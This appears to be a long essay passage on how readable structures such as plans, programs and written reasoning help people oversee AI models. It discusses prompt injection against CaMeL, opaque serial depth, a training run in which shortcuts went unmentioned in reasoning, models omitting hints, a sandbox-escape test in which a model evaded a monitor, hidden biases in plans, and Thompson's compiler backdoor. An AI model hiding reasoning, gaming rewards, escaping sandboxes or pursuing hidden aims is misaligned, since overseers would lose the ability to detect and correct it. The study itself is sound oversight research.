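Suppose the bank used CaMeL to decide whether an applicant's income covers the repayments and to send the result. The planner might write:

```
file = read_file(applicant)
income = reader("What is the monthly income?", file)
if income >= repayment:
    send_letter(applicant, "approved")
else:
    send_letter(applicant, "refused")
```

An interpreter runs these lines and records where each value came from, including that the income figure depends on the file. Before using a tool, it can check those origins against a policy, such as one that forbids sending private data to anyone without permission to read it. If a payslip contained hidden instructions to email the file to a stranger, they would never reach the planner, and the program has no step that would send the email.

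Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) specify in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that the guarantee prevents outside data from adding new branches to the program, but not from affecting which existing branch runs. Text in the payslip could still lead the reader to report too high an income, and the program would then send the approval letter.

CaMeL blocks attacks very well but completes fewer tasks. In *SecureClaw* (2026), the developers of a rival defence tested an adapted version of CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark for attacks on agents. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but the adapted version completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for the rival system.

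Peters-Gill and colleagues tested teams of agents that delegate work to each other. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% of the time when each agent used it. The remaining weakness was that one agent could pass outside text to another as part of an instruction, and the second would treat it as a trusted request. Sending instructions and data separately lowered the success rate to 0.0%, but the agents completed fewer tasks.

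The planner's isolation makes some jobs much harder. CaMeL can't easily handle a request to do whatever an email asks, because the steps are in the email, which the planner can't see. Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. The planner can't see the screen either, so it has to write instructions in advance for every situation it expects, such as a cookie banner that might appear. On OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, the adapted version kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models.

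Its programs averaged 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and about 4 branches for CaMeL on AgentDojo. Roughly half of each plan was fallback code that didn't execute in a given run. Planning in advance is a good way to keep outside text from taking control, but few people would read 213 lines before letting an agent change a browser setting.

### If the planner has its own aim

CaMeL's guarantee assumes that the planning model can be trusted. Foerster and colleagues consider an attacker who can tamper with web pages but has no access to that model. If the model wrote a harmful step to serve a hidden aim, the interpreter would run it like any other. A policy might block the step, but only if someone had thought to forbid it.

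Keeping the planner away from outside data limits what a dishonest planner could do. At the bank, it can't see the applicant's file, so to treat people from one district more harshly, it would have to write a line that asks the reader for the address, and a reviewer could spot that line. This protection disappears if the request mentions the district.

The reader does see the file, so it could understate the income of people from that district without any change to the program. The record of where values came from would correctly show that the figure depended on the file, but not that the reader had altered the figure. To catch this, an officer would have to compare the figure with the payslip, just as she would have to check the three facts on the original loan form.

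### What an approved plan doesn't settle

Even a plan that runs exactly as written can leave important decisions to a model. In a demonstration by Hellert and colleagues, a user asks Osprey which wind turbines need maintenance. The fourth of the plan's six steps looks up performance standards, under which a turbine below 75% needs maintenance. In the fifth, a language model plans its own analysis and writes code to calculate each turbine's performance. Someone who approved the six steps would not know how the code would handle missing readings or days without wind, and either choice could move a turbine across the 75% line.

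In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied choices that coding agents make during long tasks without pointing them out to the user. In one case, an agent's cleanup code risked deleting saved data that the user needed. They collected 100 real sessions in which the user later objected to such a choice, gave eight AI monitors the record up to that point, and asked them to identify what the user should check. The monitors scored between 0.26 and 0.52 out of 1, even though they could see what the agent had done, and someone who reads only the plan has less information than they did.

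A plan also usually omits what the agent must leave unchanged. *Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of postponing a project briefing by a day. The calendar entry and the team announcement have to change, but a flight booking must stay as it is. A step such as "update the schedule" could look fine to the user and still lead the agent to change the flight.

The approver usually doesn't see the alternatives either. Suppose a plan schedules the magnet test for a working day, when it might disturb other experiments. An operator might approve it without realising that the model could have proposed waiting for a maintenance day. Kumar and colleagues raise a similar concern about spreadsheets. Most people answered the agent's questions and left its plan unchanged, so the agent's view of what mattered may have shaped the result. An operator can ask for a second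 plan, but the same model would write it and could leave out the same option.

### Checking the result as well as the plan

Yang and colleagues propose that people should specify the result they want instead of supervising the steps. In their system, TaskVM, the user lists what must change and what must stay the same. A separate checker then looks at fresh screenshots to see what the applications actually show. The task counts as complete only if

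S_observed ⊨ S_desired and S_observed ⊨ S_preserve,

which means that the observed state satisfies both lists. For the briefing, the calendar and announcement must show the new date and the flight booking must be unchanged. It doesn't matter which steps the agent took or whether it reported success.

On 36 tasks, TaskVM met every requirement in 21, compared with 18 for an agent that acted directly and 17 for one that planned first. Its three-task lead over the direct agent could easily be chance, and it took about 2.2 times as long. In a separate comparison that gave the agents extra instructions, Yang and colleagues could show only that TaskVM was unlikely to be more than 10 percentage points worse than the direct agent.

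They also compared TaskVM with a chat interface in a study of 37 people, using recordings so that the agent behaved identically in both. Participants rated their trust at 5.5 out of 7 with TaskVM and 4.4 with chat, but their attempts to correct the agent succeeded equally often, in 18 of 35 scored cases with each interface. People also preferred the plan mode for spreadsheets, although it did not improve their performance.

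Checking the result still has an advantage over approving the plan. The checker compares the flight booking with what the user asked for, so it can catch a change whether the cause was a planning mistake, a prompt injection or a hidden aim. This works only for facts that someone listed and that appear on the screen. The checker is also a language model, and in these tests it was the same model as the agent. It worked from its own screenshots and didn't see the agent's reasoning, but it could still misread a screen the same way as the agent.

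The check also comes after the action, so actions that nobody can reverse, such as a completed payment, still need approval beforehand. TaskVM distinguishes these from actions that it can undo, such as ticking a box, and actions that it can only compensate for, such as sending a mistaken message. At the accelerator, an operator could approve the measurement script and then check that every gap had returned to its original setting. That would catch a script that left a magnet in the wrong position, but not one that moved the magnet too fast.

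## Written reasoning and the computation it leaves hidden

Ordinary software executes the programs and plans described so far, but a language model both writes a chain of thought and reads it to produce an answer, with no fixed rule for how the answer must follow from the reasoning. Long computations still have to pass partly through the text, because the model can do only a limited amount of step-by-step computation before it has to write something down.

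### Why long reasoning has to pass through the text

Most language models are transformers, which produce text one token at a time. A transformer chooses each token by passing the text so far through a fixed stack of layers. Within the stack, results can move to a later layer or a later token, but never to an earlier layer. So the last layer's result can return to the first layer only as a token, which a person can read.

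Each layer does many calculations at once, so the limited number of layers constrains only tasks whose steps depend on each other. Adding 1,000 numbers takes ten rounds, because a network can add them in pairs, then add pairs of the sums, and so on. Chess is harder to split up, because whether a move is good depends on the best reply, which depends on the best answer to that reply. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) point out in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* that, under widely believed conjectures, no shallow computation of reasonable size can solve certain planning problems. To solve such a problem, a transformer has to spread the work over many tokens.

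So some tasks need the text, but that doesn't make the text a full account of the decision. The loan form gave y = h(s), where the fixed rule h saw only the structure s. With a chain of thought, the equations are

s = g(x), y = g(x, s).

The same opaque network g writes the reasoning and the answer, and it receives the question x as input both times. Suppose the bank has a language model decide on an application. The model writes that a missed payment outweighs a steady income, and then refuses. When it writes "refused", its input still includes the whole file, with the applicant's address. If an officer corrects the line about the missed payment, the model may still refuse, because the file is a side channel that can affect the answer without passing through the written reasoning. She also can't read the rule that turned the reasoning into a refusal, since no such rule exists outside the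 network.

If the case is easy enough, the model may have chosen its answer before writing any reasoning. And as nostalgebraist argues, even if the answer depended on the written reasoning alone, that reasoning might not describe how the model reached it.

### Counting the steps between readable points

Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of computation a system can perform between readable steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind formally defined it in March 2026. Engineers can disagree about what a layer is, and some layers do more computation than others, so counting layers would be simpler but less reliable.

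The definition instead breaks a network into a circuit of small operations called gates. A gate either combines two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or applies a function to one number. The depth of a circuit is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to an output. Many circuits can compute the same function f, so the depth of f is that of the shallowest one:

Depth(f) = min over circuits C of (max over paths P in C of the length of P).

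The circuits must also be of reasonable size, formally at most polynomial in the network's number of parameters. Without that limit, any network would count as shallow, because its computation could be replaced by a table listing the answer to every possible input.

Someone then marks which values in the circuit are readable. For an ordinary language model, these are the tokens. The opaque serial depth is the greatest depth between a readable value and the readable values that feed into it.

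Brown-Cohen and colleagues work through a tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Each hidden unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and replaces a negative result with zero, a step called ReLU. The output unit computes a weighted sum without ReLU.

| Part of the network | Multiply | Add | ReLU | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First layer (one input per unit) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
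| Second layer (four inputs per unit) | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Output (four inputs) | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Whole network | | | | 9 |

Adding four numbers takes two steps, because the network first adds two pairs and then adds the results. The network performs 47 operations, but most run in parallel, so its depth is only 9.

The same method works on real models. Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google, has 26 layers. In 22 of them, each token can draw only on the most recent 512 tokens, and each of these layers has a depth of 169. The other four can draw on the whole text of T tokens, and each has a depth of 151 + 2 · log₂ T. Looking up the input token adds 19, and the final steps add 17 and 12:

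19 + 22 · 169 + 4 · (151 + 2 · log₂ T) + 17 + 12 = 4,370 + 8 · log₂ T.

At the model's maximum of 32,768 tokens, log₂ T is 15, so the depth is at most 4,490. The 27B version has roughly 27 times as many parameters, but its bound is 11,662, only about 2.6 times as high. Longer texts also barely raise the bound, since doubling T adds just 8 steps for the small model.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote a program that does the calculation in seconds, though its bounds are about 28% higher than those they worked out by hand. It gave a depth of 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for each token, and 11,268 for a standard model of similar active size. They infer that the mixture design probably lowers depth, but their mixture model had 28 layers and the standard one 48, which could explain much of the gap. Later figures for Gemma 4 show a greater depth for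 the 26B mixture model (21,235) than for the standard 31B one (13,750).

### What depth can say about hidden planning

Each of the 4,490 steps in Gemma 3 1B's depth is a single operation, such as an addition, so the figure doesn't count the thoughts the model can have before it writes a word. Much of the depth comes from adding up long lists of numbers. The figure is also an upper bound, because nobody knows the shallowest circuit for a large network, so researchers calculate the depth of one circuit that works.

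The number also depends on what counts as one step. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, count any function of two 32-bit numbers as one step and get 1,954 for the same model. They recommend that companies with secret designs report depth as a multiple of a public model's depth, with both calculated by the same rules.

A long path may not involve any thinking. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open model, each of the 61 layers twice runs a procedure that repeatedly rescales a table of 16 numbers. Each run adds about 100 to the depth, so together they account for about 12,200 (100 · 2 · 61), most of the model's total. The procedure has no learned parameters and can't plan anything. Sheffield and colleagues call this a flaw in their definition.

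Low depth limits long covert plans much more than simple covert preferences. Sheffield and colleagues, most of them at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, worry about tasks such as secretly starting an unauthorised copy of a model inside a company. The model would probably have to develop a strategy, find problems with it and revise it, and a shallow model would have to do much of this in writing. Treating applicants from one district more harshly takes far less reasoning. The model only has to recognise the address and lean towards refusal, and a few layers could do that without leaving a trace in the text.

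It also helps to test what models can do without writing. In December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results for maths problems that models had to answer with no written working. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The models AISI had tested before could only solve problems that would take up to about 6 minutes.

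Part of that jump may come from greater depth. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) repeats a press report that Astra uses "recurrent depth", in which a model runs its layers more than once before producing a token. Running the whole stack k times multiplies the depth by k. OpenAI's chief scientist replied that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues think Astra's depth could still be two or three times that of OpenAI's previous best models. Minutes of student work and circuit depth aren't directly comparable, but models are probably also getting better at using the depth they have, which a measure of the architecture alone would miss.

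### One model, two very different depths

All these bounds treat tokens as readable and everything else as unreadable. Some designs pass information other than tokens from one step to the next. In Meta's COCONUT, the model feeds the numbers from its last layer back into its first layer instead of turning them into a token. If nobody can read those numbers, 1,000 such steps multiply the depth of the hidden computation by 1,000. A model that stored unreadable memories and built on them in later conversations would have no fixed limit on that depth.

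DiffusionGemma, which Google released in 2026, is a harder case to classify. It doesn't write from left to right. It starts with a block of random tokens, called a canvas, and revises the whole block in up to 48 steps. From each step to the next it passes on the canvas, which people can read, and also a list of numbers for each position, which they can't read directly. The lists form a matrix

S = softmax(ℓ) · W,

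where ℓ holds the model's score for every possible token at each position, softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and W holds a list of numbers for each token. If the model gives "late" a probability of 0.6 and "missed" 0.4 at some position, it passes on 0.6 times the numbers for "late" plus 0.4 times those for "missed".

*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) calculates the model's depth with and without the assumption that people can read this mixture.

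| Model | What counts as readable | Depth (upper bound) | Compared with Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | Tokens | 21,235 | 1.0 |
| DiffusionGemma | Tokens and the mixtures | 23,571 | 1.1 |
| DiffusionGemma | Only the prompt and final text | 608,016 | 28.6 |

The larger figure assumes all 48 steps. The model usually stops after 12 to 16, so its typical depth would be about a third of that figure. Even so, what we call readable matters far more than any difference between the Gemma 3 models.

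Engels and colleagues tested whether the smaller figure is justified. They cut each mixture down to its eight most probable tokens, or to tokens with a probability above 0.03. Neither cut lowered DiffusionGemma's performance on tests of coding, maths and science, so the discarded tokens seemed unnecessary. They then ran the model on 800 real user prompts to see what the remaining tokens were. Those above the probability threshold were mostly the word that ended up in that position, a similar word or one from a nearby position. Many of the top eight were harder to interpret, because late in the process one token often had nearly all the probability and the other seven were more or less arbitrary.

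This is good evidence that the mixtures mostly hold guesses at the final text. It doesn't rule out a hidden code, though, because the stripped-down mixtures kept the exact probabilities of the remaining tokens. Decimals of that kind let the digit classifier tell odd from even with two useless concepts.

Even when the text at each step is readable, it may not show why the model moved from one step to the next. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a diffusion model whose canvas reads "The answer is 8" at one step and "The answer is 7" at the next. A reader can see that the model changed its guess, but not why. An ordinary chain of thought usually explains such changes better because it imitates the way people write out arguments, but depth doesn't measure this difference. Engels and colleagues found that monitors could learn about as much from DiffusionGemma's text as from Gemma 4's,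 but they warn that a model with different training might use its mixtures in less readable ways.

### Text that descends from human language

Sheffield and colleagues reject the lower figure and class DiffusionGemma as a high-depth model. In September 2026, they proposed a criterion based on where a model's symbols come from. Tokens count as a readable bottleneck if they meet three conditions:

- The model first learned to produce them by imitating material that people can understand. Code, images and audio count as well as prose.
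- The model can output only tokens whose meanings come from that training. This excludes newly invented symbols and blends of several tokens, such as DiffusionGemma's mixtures.
- Developers haven't changed the model to treat the tokens as another kind of data.

The last condition closes a loophole in which a developer trains one network to write a model's internal numbers out as long passages of English and another to turn the English back into numbers. The networks would exchange only text, but training would have rewarded only accurate storage of the numbers, so the words could lose their ordinary meaning. Sheffield and colleagues also exclude training that sends corrections backwards through the tokens as if they were adjustable numbers, since this could turn the tokens into a private code.

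The criterion is useful because a company can apply it before training starts, using only the planned design. To make that possible, Sheffield and colleagues deliberately ignore the effects of ordinary later training. If a model's readable English reasoning gradually turns into fragments that nobody can follow during reinforcement learning, which rewards it for getting tasks right, its depth score stays the same. They admit this, and they also let a model keep its low score after learning from another model's garbled reasoning.

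That seems a reasonable choice for a measure meant to warn companies away from designs like COCONUT, but it doesn't help someone decide whether to believe a particular transcript. Adding a rule that the text must stay legible might even do harm, because it would give developers a reason to train the reasoning to look clean.

One check on a finished model is to reword its reasoning as it goes along and see whether it still solves the task. If the model hides information in odd word choices, rewording should destroy that information and performance should drop. But performance can also drop when nothing is hidden, for example because rewording removes words that express doubt. The rewording must also be frequent, or the model could finish some hidden reasoning between rewordings and then state the result in plain words. A model that used "good" to mean "bad" throughout would still pass, just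 as a car that swaps its labels for pedestrians and red lights still stops at the right times. Sheffield and colleagues think a model is unlikely to stumble on such a sophisticated code.

### Google's accidental penalty

Later training can also change what the text mentions while leaving it legible. In October 2026, Google described a small training run, not part of any product, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. A shortcut is a way of earning the reward without doing the task properly. The details are in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), and Cheng (2026) quotes the main passage in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

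During the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who read only the reasoning might have concluded that the penalty had worked.

If the features track the shortcuts themselves, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were about 126 at the end. Unmentioned shortcuts would have risen from about 11 to about 46, while mentioned ones fell only from 89 to 80. So the penalty removed few open admissions, and nearly all the extra shortcuts were unmentioned.

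Google also looked at a similar run in which the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop. The result comes from one small run with one comparison, so the exact percentages may not carry over to larger models. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives it as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

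Avoiding direct penalties may not be enough. Sheffield and colleagues cite a 2025 finding that training only on a model's outputs can also affect its reasoning. A model trained never to mention something in its answers may stop mentioning it in its reasoning too. Developers who keep adjusting a model until a monitor that reads its reasoning stops raising alarms may also be selecting, without meaning to, for reasoning that the monitor can't catch.

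### Omissions without any penalty

Models leave things out of their written reasoning even when they aren't penalised for including them. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured answer A. When the hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39%. Both models are now old, but the models that Jia and colleagues trained to repair code in 2026 mentioned their lookup tables just as rarely.

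Using a hint takes very little serial computation. The model reads the hint, and the hinted answer becomes a little more likely. Opaque serial depth therefore gives no reason to expect the hint to appear in the text.

Models can also keep a specified subject out of their written reasoning when asked. In AISI's tests, recent models did this better than earlier ones, but they still had difficulty when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. AISI gave the models explicit instructions, so the results don't show how often models leave things out in normal use. Cheng notes that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher than all current models on a different benchmark for the same ability. Nobody knew this when the model was released, because the benchmark didn't exist yet.

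Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the full report behind AISI's results, that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than they expected.

### Why reading the text still helps

The best argument for monitoring is that it is much harder for a model to omit reasoning that it needs to write down to do the task. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite two 2025 studies that used tasks models did well only if they reasoned in writing. In both studies, researchers looked for prompts that would let a model get past a monitor while still doing the task well, but the models struggled to do so. This fits with the results on hints, because a model can use a hint without writing anything.

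The argument gets weaker as models become able to reason more without writing it down. If misdeeds are like maths problems in this respect, the models AISI tested before Astra could not have carried out a misdeed that took 20 minutes of reasoning without writing some of it down, but Astra could. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also accept that transformers can in theory hide messages in text so well that no monitor could detect them, and they expect that enough training aimed at this would eventually succeed.

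Without the written reasoning, monitors would have only the model's actions to go on. Engels and colleagues point to research in which monitors that read the reasoning did far better than those that didn't, and note that misbehaviour often shows up only in the reasoning. That also makes detection fragile in such cases. Brodsky's *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (2026) reports on research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong.

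AISI had models try to break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of its attempts. That excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try. Earlier models' undetected escape rate was below 15%. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. The published figures don't show how many more escapes it would have caught by reading the reasoning too.

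AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes the usual practice as having one AI model review both the actions and the reasoning of another. A monitor that sees both can notice when they don't match, for instance when the reasoning describes a general method but the code contains a table of answers. According to 凤凰网科技, AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the decline in monitorability will reverse by itself.

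Written reasoning is better evidence that a model used a factor than that it ignored one. If the model's reasoning for refusing a loan mentions the applicant's district, the loan officer has strong reason to halt the application, because a model is unlikely to cite an embarrassing factor it didn't use. If the reasoning doesn't mention the district, she learns very little, since a model can use an address without mentioning it. To find out whether it did, she could change the address in the file, run the model again several times and see whether the refusals continue.

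## How a hidden aim could survive faithful execution

A loan officer can change the address in a file and rerun the model to learn something about the decision without relying on the model's explanation. Every design covered so far allows some check of this kind, but some checks reveal much more than others. The difference matters most if the generator has a hidden aim, meaning any consistent influence on the structures it produces that isn't stated in them. Such an aim could be deliberate or an accident of training.

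### What people can check without trusting the generator

| Structure | What the design guarantees | What stays hidden | Check that doesn't rely on the generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts with human labels | With yes-or-no entries and no side channel, the answer depends only on the list | Whether an entry reflects the named feature or some other clue | Compare entries with the picture; cover the feature and see whether the entry changes |
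| Concepts with machine labels | The same, under the same conditions | Also what the labelling model took each word to mean | Have experts label a random sample |
| Driving symbols | The action follows the rule, given the symbols | What each symbol stands for | Compare symbols with labelled frames, including rare ones |
| Programs | The output is what the code computes | Why the model chose these facts, numbers and steps | Change inputs and rerun; use tests the model hasn't seen |
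| Machine-checked proofs | The theorem holds as written | Whether the theorem is the one people meant | Run the kernel, then read the statement and its definitions |
| Approved plans | If a runtime enforces the plan, steps run in the approved order | Options the plan left out; choices made within a step | Compare the result with a list of what should and shouldn't change |
| Chain of thought | No fixed link from text to answer, though long serial reasoning must pass partly through the text | Any influence simple enough to need no writing | Change one fact in the input and rerun several times |

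Most of these checks compare the structure with evidence the generator didn't produce, such as a photograph or a payslip, so they are only as good as that evidence. A proof kernel can check every step because it needs no evidence about the world, but an inspector with a blurred dashcam frame may be unable to tell whether a symbol is right.

### The argument that opacity only moves

The case against bottlenecks can be set out in four premises and a conclusion:

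1. The decision depends on the structure and on nothing else.
2. An opaque network produces the structure.
3. Reading the structure doesn't show why the network produced this one and not another.
4. Unless people know why the network produced it, they can't rule out that a hidden aim affected the decision.
5. The readable step therefore moves the opacity without reducing it.

The first premise describes a well-built system, and many systems fall short of it. Examples include concept models with a side channel and language models that reread the whole question before they answer. Part of the decision in these systems bypasses the inspectable steps, so some of the opacity stays where it was.

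The second premise is true of every case here, but only for part of the structure. People wrote the traffic rule, and they can write a theorem's statement before a model searches for the proof. The network then has no influence over those parts.

The third premise is also mostly true. A lookup table in a program shows how the program passes its tests, but not what in training led the model to write it. An entry such as "missed a payment: yes" shows nothing about where it came from.

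The fourth premise is the weak one, because we can rule out the effects of the network's reasons without knowing what they are. A sound proof-checking kernel won't accept a false theorem, whoever wrote the proof, and an officer who has confirmed all three facts in a loan file has ruled out any effect of those reasons on that decision.

So the argument supports only the narrower conclusion that a hidden aim must act through choices the available checks leave open. How much room that leaves depends on how many such choices there are.

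### How many bits can get through

Information theory puts a ceiling on what any bottleneck lets through. If the output Y depends on the input X only through the structure S, then

I(X; Y) ≤ I(X; S) ≤ H(S).

As before, I measures how much information one quantity gives about another. H(S) is the entropy of the structure, the average number of bits needed to record which structure occurred. A structure with k possible values has an entropy of at most log₂ k. The bank's three yes-or-no facts have eight possible combinations, so at most three bits about the applicant can reach the rule, however much information the file contains.

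The upper limit on how much information the inspectable steps can carry is often far too high to be useful. A list of 112 yes-or-no bird attributes can carry up to 112 bits, while naming one of 200 species takes only about 7.6 bits (log₂ 200). Giving each of the 11,788 photographs its own pattern would take about 13.5 bits. If the attributes are 32-bit scores instead, the limit rises to 3,584 bits.

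A low H(S) isn't reassuring in itself, either. If the network uses the bird attributes as a code for the species, only 200 lists are possible, so H(S) is at most 7.6 bits and the bottleneck looks tight. But the bound limits only the number of bits, not what they mean, and a single bit is enough to refuse someone a loan because of where she lives.

For a hidden aim, a better measure is the freedom that remains after the checks. Let A(x) be the set of structures that would pass review for an input x, and consider the outputs they lead to:

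R(x) = {h(s) : s in A(x)}.

If R(x) contains only one result, why the network selects one structure over another doesn't affect the outcome, just as different valid proofs of a theorem all establish the same theorem. If R(x) contains several results, the network's selection determines which one occurs, and the network can make that selection without making a false entry.

### One supplier in 60 plans out of 100

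Suppose the bank also has an agent that buys office supplies. It writes a plan for each purchase, a manager approves the plan, and a runtime carries it out exactly. For each of 100 purchases, the same three suppliers offer the same goods at the same price, with the same delivery time. The agent chooses supplier A 60 times.

Each plan names a qualified supplier and a fair price, and the manager would have been just as right to approve either alternative. She could read all 100 plans carefully and find nothing to object to.

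The pattern shows up only when she counts. An agent that chose at random would pick supplier A about 33 times, with a standard deviation of

√(100 · ⅓ · ⅔) ≈ 4.7.

Sixty is 5.7 standard deviations above 33. The chance of random choices producing 60 or more is about one in 23 million. Something is steering the agent towards supplier A, and it appears in none of the plans.

The count doesn't show what that something is. Whoever trained the model could have deliberately made it favor supplier A, or the model could favor whichever supplier is listed first, which is usually A. Order can affect a model's answer. In *The Standard Interpretable Model*, Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026) asked models that accept both images and text which of two pictures was redder. With two of the models, swapping the pictures could change the answer.

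The manager can test that explanation without looking inside the network, by shuffling the order of the suppliers and running the requests again. If the agent now favours whichever supplier comes first, the cause is the order. If it still favours supplier A, she can swap the names on the offers and see whether its preference follows the name or the offer.

### When there is nothing to count

A weak preference takes many cases to detect. If the agent chose supplier A 40% of the time, it would choose A in about 40 of 100 plans, which is well within the range of chance. The manager would need about 450 plans for the excess over chance to reach three standard deviations.

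A preference that operates only in rare cases is harder to detect. Suppose the agent chooses fairly among three suppliers in 95 routine purchases but always picks supplier A for the five largest contracts. Supplier A would get most of the money but about 37 of the 100 purchases, which is unremarkable. Checking the five largest contracts separately would help, since the chance of all five going to supplier A at random is only one in 243. However, a manager who also sorted the plans in many other ways, such as by month, department or city, would eventually find an equally unlikely pattern even if the agent had no hidden preference.

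Counting how often the agent picks each supplier also requires agreement on which suppliers are equally good. In practice, one may be cheaper and another may deliver faster, so the agent can truthfully cite price on Monday and speed on Tuesday. There is then no reason to expect each of three suppliers to be chosen a third of the time. The bank could fix this by deciding in advance how much a day's delay is worth, but people may never agree on the weights for harder choices, such as which applicants deserve a second look.

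Some decisions happen only once. Suppose the agent chooses a company to hold the bank's records for the next ten years. A fair agent would pick supplier A a third of the time, so a single choice of A is almost no evidence of a hidden preference. The bank could run the planner 100 times before signing and count the results, but that works only if the model behaves the same in those trial runs as it would in the real decision.

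When the options really are equal, the simplest remedy is to take the choice away from the agent. The agent can list every supplier that qualifies, and ordinary software can draw one at random. The agent could still leave a supplier off the list, but someone can check the list against a register.

### A thermostat with 365 knobs

Pietro Barbiero and his co-authors would say that the argument that opacity only moves demands too much. They compare an interpretable model to a thermostat whose owner has lost the manual. He learns which settings are comfortable by turning the wheel and noticing whether he sweats, so he understands the wheel without knowing any electronics.

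Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, turn this into a definition. A person can run the model and translate its answer into her own terms, or translate the inputs first and work out the answer herself. The model is interpretable to her if both routes always give the same result:

τ(m(x)) = u(τ(x)),

where m is the model, τ the translation and u the person's own reasoning. On this view interpretability is always relative to a particular person and to inputs she already understands. What happened before those inputs is a separate question.

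That seems right but incomplete. An officer who has checked the three facts on a loan form understands everything she needs to about the refusal, but only because she checked them, and the definition can't replace that check. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* describes a model that recognises digits under Latin names but swaps the words for zero and one. If a translation swaps them back, both routes still agree on whether the digit is even, but a reader who took the Latin at face value would be wrong about every digit.

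The thermostat also illustrates hidden selection. To show how a complicated system can stay readable, Barbiero and colleagues imagine a thermostat with 365 knobs, only one of which works each day, and a light that shows which one. The owner only has to understand one knob at a time, but may well want to know what controls the light. Barbiero and colleagues acknowledge this about models that store a fixed set of rules and pick one for each input, where people can verify the rules but the choice among them depends on the input.

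In lecture slides, Barbiero and colleagues suggest a partial answer, which is to check whether a property holds for every rule the network could select. If the bank stored 20 rules, an auditor could confirm that all 20 approve anyone with enough income, no missed payment and no recent change of job. The network's choice of rule could then never cause such an applicant to be rejected, but it could still greatly affect everyone else.

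*The Standard Interpretable Model*, by Barbiero and colleagues, sets three conditions for a person to understand a model: its concepts must mean what she means by them, the concepts must determine the output, and the rule connecting the two must be simple enough for her to follow. Of the dozens of existing methods the paper compares, many guarantee the second and third conditions through their architecture, but none guarantees the first. Designers assume that the meanings match, train the model towards a match, or try to repair mismatches afterwards.

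A model's poor judgments can sometimes be repaired. One of the models that had trouble judging redness ranked the pictures perfectly once the researchers matched each picture to the nearest of a set of examples sorted by redness. But this required someone who already knew the right order of the examples.

Their condition for matching meanings also has a gap. The version they use for training requires that whenever a person judges one case to have more of a concept than another, the model also gives that case a higher score. For a yes-or-no fact such as a missed payment, this means every true "yes" must score above every true "no". The scores among the yeses can still vary freely, so their decimals could encode a postcode.

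Barbiero and colleagues also claim that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is an artefact of design. They trained small language models on simple stories, using 623 named concepts. With an ordinary side channel, changing a concept had about a third of the effect it had in a model without a side channel. Their own design kept most of the effect by training the concept part as if the side channel didn't exist, and it predicted text better than the other interpretable models they tried.

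With the side channel switched off, though, the model's perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, was close to that of the plain concept model, whose perplexity was more than ten times that of an opaque model. Much of the accuracy therefore came from the side channel, which nobody can read. An engineer can isolate what the named concepts contribute, which is valuable, but a hidden aim could be in the side channel.

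### A bug with no trace in the source

The worry that readable code can hide something is much older than language models. In his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson (1984) described an attack that leaves no trace in the source code.

The attack uses the C compiler, which is itself written in C, so engineers compile each new version with the previous one. Thompson first shows how information can innocently disappear from the source this way. Suppose engineers want the compiler to accept `\v` as a name for the vertical tab, which is character number 11. They write 11 into the source once and compile it. From then on, the source can define `\v` as `\v`. The number then exists only in the compiler's machine code, which passes it on each time it compiles a new version.

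A saboteur can do the same with a back door:

1. He changes the compiler so that, whenever it compiles the Unix login program, it adds a secret password that works for every account. Anyone who read the compiler's source would notice.
2. He adds a second change, which recognises when the compiler is compiling itself and inserts both changes into the result.
3. He compiles this version, installs it, and deletes both changes from the source.

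The source code of the compiler and the login program is now clean. Reviewers can read every line and find nothing, yet each new compiler contains the back door and adds it to the login program. Thompson concludes, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself."

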